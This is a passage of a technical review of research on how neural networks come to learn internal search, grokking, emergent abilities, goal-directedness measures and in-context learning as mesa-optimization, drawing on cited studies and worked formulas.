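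Their network also copied a search that someone else had carried out. A network might instead develop search because searching earns a reward, which is closer to what people writing about learned optimizers have in mind. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses an agent that explores a tree without knowing its layout in advance. The agent trains first on trees with one level of branches and then on trees with two.

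After the first stage, the agent succeeds on one-level trees but still fails on deeper ones, because once it has tried everything below a junction, it usually doesn't go back up to try another branch. One-level trees never require this, since their only junction is the root. Training on two-level trees corrects the remaining weights, and the agent can then search trees much deeper than any it has trained on. The agent could already do the rest of the search, so this small addition to its algorithm is immediately useful and greatly extends what it can search.

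The stages may be essential. *RL4RLA* (2026) reports a similar experiment with a program that assembles linear algebra algorithms from smaller operations, rather than training a network's weights to contain them. For one algorithm, a randomized version of Newton's method, the program succeeded every time when it worked through a full sequence of simpler versions, and failed every time when the researchers left out any stage. Once it had a correct basic algorithm, most later improvements succeeded almost every time.

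The researchers could choose useful stages because they knew which algorithm they wanted. Nobody arranges a language model's training data this way for every kind of search the model might learn. The data still contain problems of many lengths and difficulties, and some may happen to form a sequence in which each step is small enough to learn. This can happen for some tasks and not others, so the same network might acquire one search gradually, another after a long plateau, and a third never.

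## Whether a jump in a score means a jump inside the network

Suppose a network must make 20 correct choices in a row to reach the exit of a maze, and it makes each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then solves the maze with probability $p^{20}$.

| Chance of a correct choice, $p$ | Average correct choices out of 20 | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
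| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom row, the network gains fewer than four correct choices per maze but solves about 70 times as many mazes. If $p$ rose at a steady rate during training, the share of mazes solved would stay close to zero for most of the run and then climb steeply. A small test makes the climb look even sharper. At $p = 0.70$ the network solves about one maze in 1,250, so a test of 200 mazes would probably record no successes.

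### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

The best-known dispute over sudden change in language models is about finished models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an emergent ability as one that small models lack and large models have, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Their explanation uses the maze calculation, with symbols in place of turns. If a model gets each symbol right with probability $p$, and an answer of $L$ symbols earns credit only when every symbol is correct, the score is roughly $p^L$. They acknowledge that symbols in a real answer are not independent, but the resulting curves still look like the published ones.

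Schaeffer and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly as model size increased when they measured the share of completely correct answers. They then counted how many symbols they would have to change to correct each of the same answers, and by this measure the models improved smoothly with size. After adding more test problems, they found that even the smallest models got more answers completely right than chance would explain.

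Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only if the model rates the correct option as the most probable. Schaeffer's team also produced new "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough score.

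A strict score can still be the right one. Getting 19 of 20 turns right doesn't get anyone out of a maze, and a developer worried about a dangerous skill cares whether a model can complete the whole task. In such cases the capability jumps, even if the skill at each step grows smoothly.

A smooth score also doesn't show that the mechanism changed smoothly, because a sudden switch to a new method barely changes the average score if the old method already handled most cases. Schaeffer and colleagues limit their claim to sharp and unpredictable changes in what models output, so it doesn't cover how the models produce those outputs.

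Some jumps also remain when the score is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints of language models on two multiple-choice exams. It measured accuracy, the probability the model gave the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. All three began to improve only after the model's general loss on text had fallen below a certain level. The last two scores have no cut-off that could create such a threshold.

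A model's general loss does not fully predict its emergent abilities either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes evidence that two models can predict text equally well but differ dramatically in these abilities when the test data differ from the training data. In 2026 the textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

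### Runs that split into two groups

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a source of jumps that a smoother score doesn't remove. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each size they trained 200 networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

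At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful networks grew gradually, and so did their average accuracy, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Most scaling studies train one network at each size, so their curves can jump simply because one network landed in the lower cluster and the next larger one landed in the upper cluster.

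Averaging over many runs misleads in the opposite way, by making a sharp difference between success and failure look gradual. Suppose that successful networks score 95%, that failures score 5%, and that the share of successes at three network sizes is 10%, 40% and 70%. The average scores are then 14%, 41% and 68%, which rise in equal steps even though no network scores near 41%.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether strict scoring had caused the split by measuring a continuous quantity, the loss on the worst symbol in each answer, and still found the two clusters.

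They also found one change that really was abrupt. The smallest networks never learned to add the longer numbers. Successful runs appeared once a network had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, and they immediately formed a separate cluster instead of gradually separating from the failures. Most networks of that size still failed, so a skill can first become learnable at a size well below the one at which a typical network learns it.

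Another of their experiments is closer to the contest between heuristics and general rules. The networks learned to turn English statements into questions, as in "My unicorn does move" and "Does my unicorn move?". A network could fit all the question examples in training by following the grammatical structure and moving the main verb's auxiliary, or by using a superficial rule based on word order, such as moving the first auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "The unicorn that can sing has moved", which the word-order rule turns into "Can the unicorn that sing has moved?".

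Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, so they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The larger networks had therefore each settled on one rule, but the random seed still affected which one.

Zhao and colleagues compared networks after training, so these clusters don't show how quickly any one network settled on its rule. But they do show that an average over runs can't answer that question, because it would rise smoothly even if every run switched abruptly at a different time.

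The same work suggests that some tipping points on multiple-choice exams come from learning the answer format. Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a small language model 80 times, then trained each copy further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the required format and others never did. A model that has just learned to reply with a valid option can gain many points without reasoning any better.

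### Grokking, seen from inside

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking, the delayed rise in performance on unseen examples, in small transformers trained on mathematical tasks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one of these networks was doing before, during and after the rise.

Their task was addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 60 + 90 is 150, which is a full turn plus 37, so the answer is 37. A one-layer transformer was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs), then rose to nearly 100%.

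The finished network places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $2\pi k a/113$, so adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn leads back to the start. The network gives each possible answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a + b - c)\right),$$

where $k$ takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight given to each circle. All five cosines equal 1 when $c$ is correct. A single circle would leave near-ties. On the circle with frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, but on the one with frequency 35 it scores −0.99. The dials that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in language models work on the same principle.

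Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by deleting individual frequencies from the network's calculation. The network did much worse when they removed any one of the five, but slightly better when they removed any of the others.

They could then go back through the checkpoints and measure the circles separately from everything else. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies contribute to its answer, so it falls as the general method improves. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are removed, so it is low as long as the network can answer those pairs from memory.

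| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Training and test losses both stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network moved from stored answers to the circles. The test loss remained high because the stored answers still interfered. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same three phases, partly overlapping, in networks that learned other operations, such as combining two reorderings of a set of objects into one. It explains that the score rises during cleanup because good test performance requires both a general solution and the absence of memorization.

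The sudden improvement therefore came mostly from the removal of the old mechanism, after the new one had formed. This supports part of Ruthenis's account, because the new mechanism existed long before it controlled the network's answers on unseen problems. But the mechanism formed gradually, which counts against his picture of parts that snap together.

### Two circuits in competition

Once the network has memorized the training pairs, its errors are so small that they barely change the weights. Weight decay keeps changing them by shrinking every weight slightly at each update, unless the gradient of the loss offsets the shrinkage. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks didn't grok without weight decay or another form of regularization, a training rule that discourages memorization. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to grok. The networks in *A Toy Model of Universality*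 also grokked with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a general one, in which weight decay favors the circuit that gives correct answers with smaller weights. Suppose that memorizing takes one unit of weight per training pair and the general circuit takes 1,000 units however many pairs there are. With about 3,800 pairs, the general circuit needs much less weight, but with 500 pairs, memorizing needs less.

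*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two new effects that this explanation predicted and that Varma and colleagues then observed. In ungrokking, a network that has already learned the general method goes back to memorizing when it is trained further on too few examples. In semi-grokking, the late rise in test accuracy stops partway when the number of examples is close to the break-even point.

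Later work broadly agrees with this account. *ExPLAIND* (2025) revisited the phases on the same task, using a method that traces behaviour jointly to parts of the model, training examples and training steps. Its transformer fitted the training pairs by about step 800 and reached 100% on the test at step 1,939, so the task does not always produce the long delay seen in the earlier experiment. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also presents the general circuit as growing gradually while the memorized information disappears. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that researchers have demonstrated such internal measures most completely in grokking.

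Nanda and colleagues also found that the delay depends on a shortage of data. With enough training pairs, the training and test losses fell together, though both still fell sharply after a number of epochs. The loss can therefore fall steeply without a long period in which memorized answers hide a better method.

The algorithm the network learns for modular addition is general, but it isn't search, because the network doesn't try out answers to see what would follow. It does score each of the 113 possible answers, as any network that chooses among fixed options does. By then, though, it has already computed the angle for $a + b$, and the scores only convert that angle into a number. Grokking therefore shows how one algorithm can replace another, and it is an open question whether a search that replaces heuristics would develop the same way.

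A shift from heuristics to an optimizer may differ from this case in two ways. The circles can contribute a little to the answer while they are still weak, whereas a search may be useless until most of its parts exist. Stored answers don't help on unseen pairs, so the test score stayed very low until the general method replaced them, but heuristics usually work on many new problems, which would leave the score less room to jump.

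The competition account suggests that weight decay could shift a network from the hand rule to breadth-first search without changing its score on mazes without loops, if search needed smaller weights. Vendrov and others doubt that it does.

### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

The measures for grokking apply to only one method of addition. Other researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, which is closer to optimization.

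MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of a system's actions. One assumes that the system acts at random, and the other that it favours actions that serve a given goal. For a single choice among $m$ actions,

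$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a) - \ln \frac{1}{m}\right], \qquad \pi_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta U(a')}}.$$

Here $U(a)$ is the expected benefit of action $a$ for the goal, $\pi_\beta(a)$ is the predicted probability of that action, and the average is taken over the system's actual actions. $\beta$ sets how strongly the prediction favours beneficial actions, and MEG uses the value that best predicts what the system does. For a longer task, MEG sums over the decisions, and $U$ includes the expected benefit from later steps.

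In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction based on the goal has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as hard to explain by chance.

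For separate two-way choices in a maze, MEG is 0.19 per choice at $p = 0.80$, 0.37 at 0.90, 0.49 at 0.95 and 0.64 at 0.99. It rises steadily over this range, while the share of mazes solved goes from 1% to 82%.

MEG avoids the distortion from requiring 20 correct choices, but it depends only on behaviour, so it cannot detect a switch from heuristics to search that leaves the routes unchanged. It can also change suddenly because of a small difference. MacDermott and colleagues point out that two almost identical systems can receive very different scores if their first moves differ and they then spend their time in different places. They suggest that methods for examining a network's internals may eventually do better.

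Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the pursuit of a goal from ability. They measure how far a model gets from random performance towards the best it could do with its existing skills:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its skills} - \text{random result}}.$$

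In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Suppose random towers averaged 15 cm, the model's towers averaged 17 cm, and towers built with full use of its skills would average 18 cm. Its goal-directedness score would be 2/3, because it gained 2 cm out of a possible 3. To estimate what a model could achieve with full use of its skills, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. Most models they tested in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task.

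A score like this could help test Ruthenis's prediction that a general planner might exist for some time before it controls much behaviour. If a model planned well when asked only to plan but not in longer tasks, its GD would be low. But the method would miss a planner that didn't show up in any of the separate tests.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, added measurements from inside the model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal and compared its moves with the optimal ones. Reflecting or rotating the grid made no significant difference. But when they added a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Those moves had a consistent target, but a measure based only on the goal would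 count them as noise.

Arghal and colleagues also used probes to recover a rough map of the grid, and plans several moves long, from the model's internal activity. The model's actions mostly agreed with both. This is better evidence of planning than behaviour alone, though a probe can find information that a network doesn't use.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts. They also trained transformers of several sizes to imitate an optimizer step by step. With increasing size, bias fell faster than variance, so inconsistency made up more of the remaining error. A network can therefore learn which way an optimizer should move before it can follow that direction reliably.

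*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively", and that methods based on a network's internals also depend on how researchers decide what counts as a goal.

Even if the measures are sound, researchers have learned little about training from them so far. MacDermott and colleagues applied MEG to fixed policies in a small grid world, Everitt and colleagues tested released models, and Arghal and colleagues examined one finished model. Everitt and colleagues proposed tracking their score during training, but no published study appears to follow MEG or GD across the checkpoints of a single run.

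The closest work is *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), which tracked agents during reinforcement learning. Over training, their actions became less random and less greedy. The paper concludes that planning capacity emerged progressively. This is weak evidence about search, because a growing set of good heuristics would also lead an agent away from greedy choices. The curves are also averages, so they could hide sudden changes.

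### Marks of a real transition

The most direct evidence of a transition would come from measuring the search mechanism itself. If researchers found the circuits in a finished maze network that spread marks through the maze and compare routes, they could repeat the two tests from the grokking work on closely spaced checkpoints. One test would switch off the search circuits to measure how well the heuristics work alone, and the other would switch off the heuristics to measure how well the search works alone. In a sudden transition, the search would go from useless to nearly complete within a small part of the training run.

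They should also plot the strength of the search on a logarithmic scale. A component that doubles at a steady rate, as products of weights do in deep linear networks, seems to appear suddenly on an ordinary plot but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one. If search needed a last piece before it could work, its growth rate would change when that piece formed, and the line would bend.

Researchers could get evidence from behaviour by testing the network on mazes where the hand rule fails, as long as the score gave credit for each correct choice. If search deepened gradually, the network would solve mazes that needed 5 steps of look-ahead first, then those that needed 6, and so on. If a complete search took over, the network would start solving mazes of many depths at about the same time. Researchers would have to check this in individual runs with different seeds, because averaging the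 runs could make sudden switches at different times look gradual.

Statistical theory suggests another sign. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe how an ideal Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data, chooses between two solutions. With $n$ training examples, it prefers the solution with the lower value of approximately

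$$n\,\ell + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. For illustration, suppose that a set of heuristics has a loss of 0.11 and a complexity of 20, and that a search has a loss of 0.10 and a complexity of 50. The learner prefers the heuristics up to about 31,000 examples and the search after that. The odds go from about 150 to 1 in favour of the heuristics to 150 to 1 against them within roughly 1,100 examples, although both terms in the formula change smoothly.

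Gradient descent is not an ideal Bayesian learner, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the connection as a hypothesis. But researchers can estimate $\lambda$ for a real network. If this measure of complexity rose sharply while the loss fell, they would know where in the training run to look for a new mechanism. They would still have to check that the mechanism was a search, since a large new set of heuristics could produce the same pattern.

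All of these tests are easier to run after training than during it. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which five frequencies to follow, and a measure built that way would miss any kind of search that training had since replaced. A general measure would have to detect search without prior knowledge of its circuits, perhaps by how much a network gains from extra thinking time. To serve as a warning, it would also have to show when the change was coming. Nanda and colleagues could see the general circuit forming thousands of epochs before the test score rose, but they could not predict when the rise would happen.

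## Transformers that come to learn from their context

A language model that reads "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:" will usually continue with "Lima", without being told that the task is to name capitals. This is in-context learning, in which a network improves at a task by reading examples of it while its weights stay the same. The learning must happen inside the forward pass, through a mechanism that no engineer programmed. In-context learning is the best-studied case of training taking a network from fixed responses to an inner learning process, and researchers can measure the new mechanism directly in small transformers.

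### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

An attention layer compares the current item in the input with earlier items and adds up information from them, giving more weight to those that match. With suitable parameters, this sum equals the result of one step of gradient descent.

Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, in which each number is double the last. Suppose an inner model predicts each number by multiplying the one before it by $\phi$, which starts at 0. It has two examples to learn from, since 2 followed 1 and 4 followed 2, and its error on them is

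$$L(\phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - \phi)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 2\phi)^2.$$

The slope at $\phi = 0$ is −10, so a step of size 0.1 raises $\phi$ to 1. The inner model now predicts that the number after 4 will be 4. The right answer is 8, but the model would have predicted 0 before the step.

An attention layer can reach the same prediction without working out $\phi$. It multiplies the current number, 4, by each earlier number to measure the match, which gives 4 for the 1 and 8 for the 2. It uses these matches to weight the numbers that came next, so the sum is 4 × 2 + 8 × 4 = 40, and scaling by 0.1 gives 4. For a current item $q$ and earlier items $k_i$ that were followed by $v_i$,

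$$\eta \sum_i v_i\,(k_i q) = \Bigl(\eta \sum_i v_i k_i\Bigr) q = \phi\, q.$$

The same identity holds when the items are lists of numbers and $\phi$ is a matrix. It requires linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that standard attention uses to turn matches into proportions.

To find out whether training produces such weights, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers to continue sequences of lists of numbers (*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, 2023). In the simplest task, a linear rule turned each list into the next. A second task hid part of the rule's input, and a third added a nonlinear function. Every sequence had a new random rule, so a network could not succeed by memorizing one.

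Networks with a single layer of linear attention learned the gradient step almost exactly, and the researchers could see it in the trained weights. Standard transformers first had to combine each item with the one before it, because the gradient step needs both together and the input supplies items one at a time. Probes showed that the first layer had learned to do this by copying the previous item into the current position.

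Deeper networks predicted better. In the example, a step of 0.2, which is 1 divided by $1^2 + 2^2$, would have taken $\phi$ straight to 2. With lists of numbers, this division becomes matrix inversion, and each extra layer can improve an approximation to the inverse. Probes found signs of this process, recovering both the rescaled input and the coming item more accurately from later layers and when the network had seen more of the sequence. The errors of three- and seven-layer networks also fell along almost the same curves as those of three and seven steps of the theoretical algorithm, which the researchers had tuned to predict well, not to imitate the networks.

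This evidence is strongest for the single layer, because in a deep network a different algorithm could produce similar errors and probe results. Still, on tasks for which a clean, repeated procedure is close to ideal, these networks apparently used a layer for each round of it, contrary to what Hobbhahn and Peigné expected. The evidence also supports their view that a network can contain more or less optimization, since every added layer brings the inner model closer to the best fit.

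The learned procedure worked on a task that training had not included. When von Oswald and colleagues gave the networks a list of inputs with their correct outputs, the error rose briefly at the start, then fell as the list grew. The networks still linked every item to the one before it, so they also treated each output as a cue for the next input, although the two were unrelated.

### When training must find the gradient step

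*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, training leads a network with one layer of linear attention to the gradient step. Each item in a training sequence is the previous item with every coordinate multiplied by its own fixed complex number of size 1. The proof assumes starting weights with a particular diagonal pattern and infinitely small training steps. It also restricts the first item of each sequence, and independent coordinates with an average of zero satisfy this restriction.

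Only two quantities, $a$ and $b$, then change during training, and their product $ab$ sets the size of the inner gradient step. Apart from constants, they follow the same equations as the two weights in Saxe and colleagues' linear network. If both start near zero, the inner learner's step stays small for a long time and then grows rapidly, as the product of the weights does in that network, without crossing any threshold.

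The assumed starting pattern already contains much of the result, because a network with that pattern performs a gradient step, only of the wrong size. The theorem therefore describes how training tunes an inner learner more than how it creates one. In simulations, however, networks that started from random weights ended with the same diagonal structure, although the step size differed between coordinates.

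Even when the proof applies, the inner learner can be poor. If the first item's coordinates follow a normal distribution, the trained network's predictions average one fifth of the correct values, however long the sequence. With long training sequences, the best product is

$$ab = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]} = \frac{3\sigma^4}{15\sigma^6} = \frac{1}{5\sigma^2},$$

where $x$ is one coordinate of the first item and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. Squared error penalizes mistakes on large values most, so training settles on a step that suits them and is too small for typical ones. The network does learn to predict correctly if each first item has a single non-zero coordinate of fixed size.

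The inner algorithm itself can change when these conditions don't hold. Zheng and colleagues proved that if every sequence starts with a list of ones, the trained network does not perform plain gradient descent. In simulations, it seemed to learn a version of gradient descent that rescales the data first. They have no general result for other starting weights and data, or for deeper networks.

### Induction heads and the sudden drop in loss

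In 2022 Olsson and colleagues described a simpler mechanism for in-context learning, which they called the induction head. If a story has introduced someone as Tamsin Okoro, this mechanism makes the model more likely to predict "Okoro" after the next "Tamsin". It takes two attention heads in successive layers. The first records at each position which word came before it. The second finds positions where the recorded word matches the current one and copies the word there. In the language models they studied, in-context learning improved at about the time these heads appeared.

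Neither head is much use without the other, so the pair might be hard for gradient descent to build. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) worked out how gradient descent builds it. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of $K$ Markov chains, which are tables giving the probability that one symbol follows another.

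The networks first learned to predict from how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence so far. When $K$ was large, the loss stayed level for a while, then dropped steeply as an induction head formed. The networks then predicted from what had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

Two numbers explain most of this change in a simplified transformer. One, $\delta$, measures how strongly the first head attends to the previous symbol, and the other, $\beta$, measures how strongly the second head looks for matches. A rough calculation suggests that only their product affects the loss at first, which would leave training with no reason to increase either of them from zero. A more careful one finds two weak patterns in the data. For example, a symbol is slightly more likely than chance to recur two places later, which rewards a little attention to the previous symbol. As a result,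 both numbers grow at nearly constant rates:

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}.$$

In these equations $N$ is the length of the sequence, $H_N$ is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}$, and $I$ and $F_1$ measure the strength of the two patterns. Once $\beta$ and $\delta$ reach about 1, the softmax sharpens the heads' attention and the loss drops abruptly, which Gibson and colleagues call a "sharp cliff".

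They tested the explanation by removing the pattern that drives $\delta$. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, because only $\beta$ was now increasing $\delta$.

A researcher who tracked the two heads would therefore see them strengthen steadily long before the drop. The theory also predicts that the wait before the drop scales with sequence length roughly as $N/\log N$ when the network predicts only the last symbol, and experiments confirmed this. Nanda and colleagues had no such prediction in their study of grokking. The prediction holds for simple gradient descent and a simple way of encoding positions, but Gibson and colleagues found that more sophisticated versions of either introduce effects that the theory doesn't account for.

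### Three circuits in succession

An induction head can only copy an answer that is already in the text. In the example of capitals, "Lima" has not appeared, so the model must work out the task and then apply it. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) studied how a small transformer learns to do this. The model was trained on three tasks, which attached different labels to the same 64 kinds of item. It read four labelled items from one task and then had to label a fifth item of a kind not among them.

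Its accuracy rose in three steps, and a different circuit formed at each one:

- At 30–40% accuracy, the network ignored the examples and relied on labels it had memorized, so it was mostly guessing among the three tasks.
- At about 75%, it also looked at which labels appeared in the examples, but not at which item each belonged to.
- At 100%, it joined each item to its label and used the pairs to identify the task.

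The second circuit is a heuristic that uses the context. Suppose there are only two tasks, an item's label is red in one and blue in the other, and no two items in a task share a label. If red appears among the examples, it must belong to another item, so the answer is blue. With $K$ kinds of item and four examples, one of the two possible labels appears with probability $4/(K-1)$. The network can otherwise only guess, so its accuracy should be

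$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1},$$

or 79% for eight kinds and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to this circuit matched the formula almost perfectly.

The steps also depend on the data. With one task, accuracy rose in a single step. In the three-task experiment, networks skipped the first circuit when there were 32 kinds of item. With 128 or more kinds, they appeared to go straight from the first to the third, presumably because the second would have improved accuracy too little to notice. As items of the same kind varied more, their labels became harder to memorize, and the networks skipped the second circuit and eventually the first as well. A slight change in the dataset can therefore determine whether networks pass through a useful halfway stage between memorizing answers and working out the task.

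When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads instead of one, accuracy rose much more smoothly. One head kept using memorized labels while the other developed towards the full method. The second head still formed the label-reading circuit first, around step 30,000, but the accuracy curve didn't show it. The opposite happened in the induction-head experiment, where the score jumped after steady internal growth.

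### How many tasks it takes

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) varied the number of training tasks over a much wider range. Each task is made from the same pictures of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels with a random transformation and randomly shuffling which label goes with which digit. The transformer reads a series of pictures with their labels and has to label the next one.

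When trained on few tasks, the networks memorized them all. They did well from the first picture and did not improve as they saw more. With more tasks, they used the examples to identify which training task they had been given, so they improved with more examples, but only on tasks from training. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, they learned new tasks from examples. After training on digits alone, they classified pictures of clothing with 62% accuracy when given 99 labelled examples. Ordinary gradient descent, given the same 99 examples one at a time, reached 51%. On small colour photographs the transformers reached only 19%, where guessing would give 10%.

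The size of a network's memory for its input predicted this ability better than its number of weights did. A network with many weights but little such memory can't store much of what it learns from a long series of examples.

These three kinds of behaviour come from separate training runs with different numbers of tasks, so they do not show that one network passes through all of them. In a run on many tasks, the loss stayed almost level for about 35,000 steps and then fell sharply. Larger batches of tasks shortened this plateau, and having more tasks in total lengthened it.

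Kirsch and colleagues also removed the plateau altogether by using the same labelling for a fixed share of every batch, which gave the network something easy to memorize first. The loss then fell smoothly, and the network still learned the general method. The same change can be sudden or gradual depending on whether the data include an easier problem that the network can learn first, as Frydenlund found for graph search. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that language contains many such problems.

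Gibson and colleagues found that the number of Markov chains determines not only whether their networks generalize, but also whether they keep doing so.

| Number of chains | What the network learns after symbol frequencies |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | To recognize which memorized chain produced the sequence |
| About 94 to 7,000 | An induction head, then slowly the memorized chains |
| Above about 7,000 | An induction head, which it keeps |

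The lower boundary comes from a race. An induction head takes about as long to form whatever the number of chains, whereas memorizing takes longer when there are more of them. Suppose that the network's prediction mixes those of two circuits,

$$\hat{\pi} = \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1 - \vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b.$$

If circuit $a$ predicts slightly better at first, training raises $\vartheta$. Circuit $b$ then affects the output less, so training improves it more slowly. A small early lead can decide the outcome, even if the losing circuit would eventually have been better. Near the boundary, some networks formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, though they differed only in their random seed. The boundary roughly doubled when the researchers slowed the learning of the induction head, and it rose tenfold when they sped up memorization by telling the network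 which chain it was reading.

The upper boundary seems to exist because a network can store only a limited number of chains. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because memorization near that boundary takes too long to observe.

### An ability that fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) reported that in-context learning could disappear if training continued long enough. Answers stored in the weights slowly replaced it while the training loss kept falling, even though in-context learning could have solved the whole task. In-context learning had looked permanent in an earlier experiment with the same set-up because training stopped before the ability peaked.

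Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied what replaces in-context learning. They trained two-layer transformers on handwritten characters from 12,800 classes, each with a fixed label. Each transformer saw two labelled characters and then had to label a third, which belonged to the same class as one of the two.

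Their most informative test swapped the labels of two characters. Suppose that character X has always had label 24 in training and Y has had 25, but the input now pairs X with 25 and Y with 24. A network will label another X as 25 if it learns from context, or as 24 if it relies on its training. The networks more often gave the label from context early in training and the label from training later on. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, and the balance between them shifted gradually.

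The later strategy still depended on the context. If the correct label was not in the input, the network did hardly better than chance. The network used stored knowledge to choose among the labels in the input, so the strategy was a hybrid of memory and in-context learning.

The two strategies also shared the second layer, whose heads copied a label from the input in both cases. The switch took place in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous item and began attending to their own position. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining parts of different checkpoints. When they gave earlier checkpoints the final second layer, the network behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. When they instead froze the first layer at some point in training, the network's behaviour hardly changed afterwards.

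They call this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition". In their set-up, in-context learning could not emerge quickly on its own, and the hybrid helped it by slowly building the second layer that both share. The hybrid then displaced in-context learning. When they made the example and the query the same image, the hybrid lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted.

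Gibson and colleagues find a similar decline in networks trained on a fixed number of chains between their two boundaries, and they interpret it as a form of overfitting. The time before memorization takes over grows roughly as $1/(7{,}000 - K)^2$, where $K$ is the number of chains, so the induction head would last about 16 times as long with 6,125 chains as with 3,500.

These networks are some evidence against Ruthenis's expectation that a general component, once present, will come to dominate the system. A more general procedure controls their output for a while, and then a narrower one replaces it, even though the training data stays the same. Gradient descent favours the general procedure only while that procedure lowers the loss faster than the alternatives.

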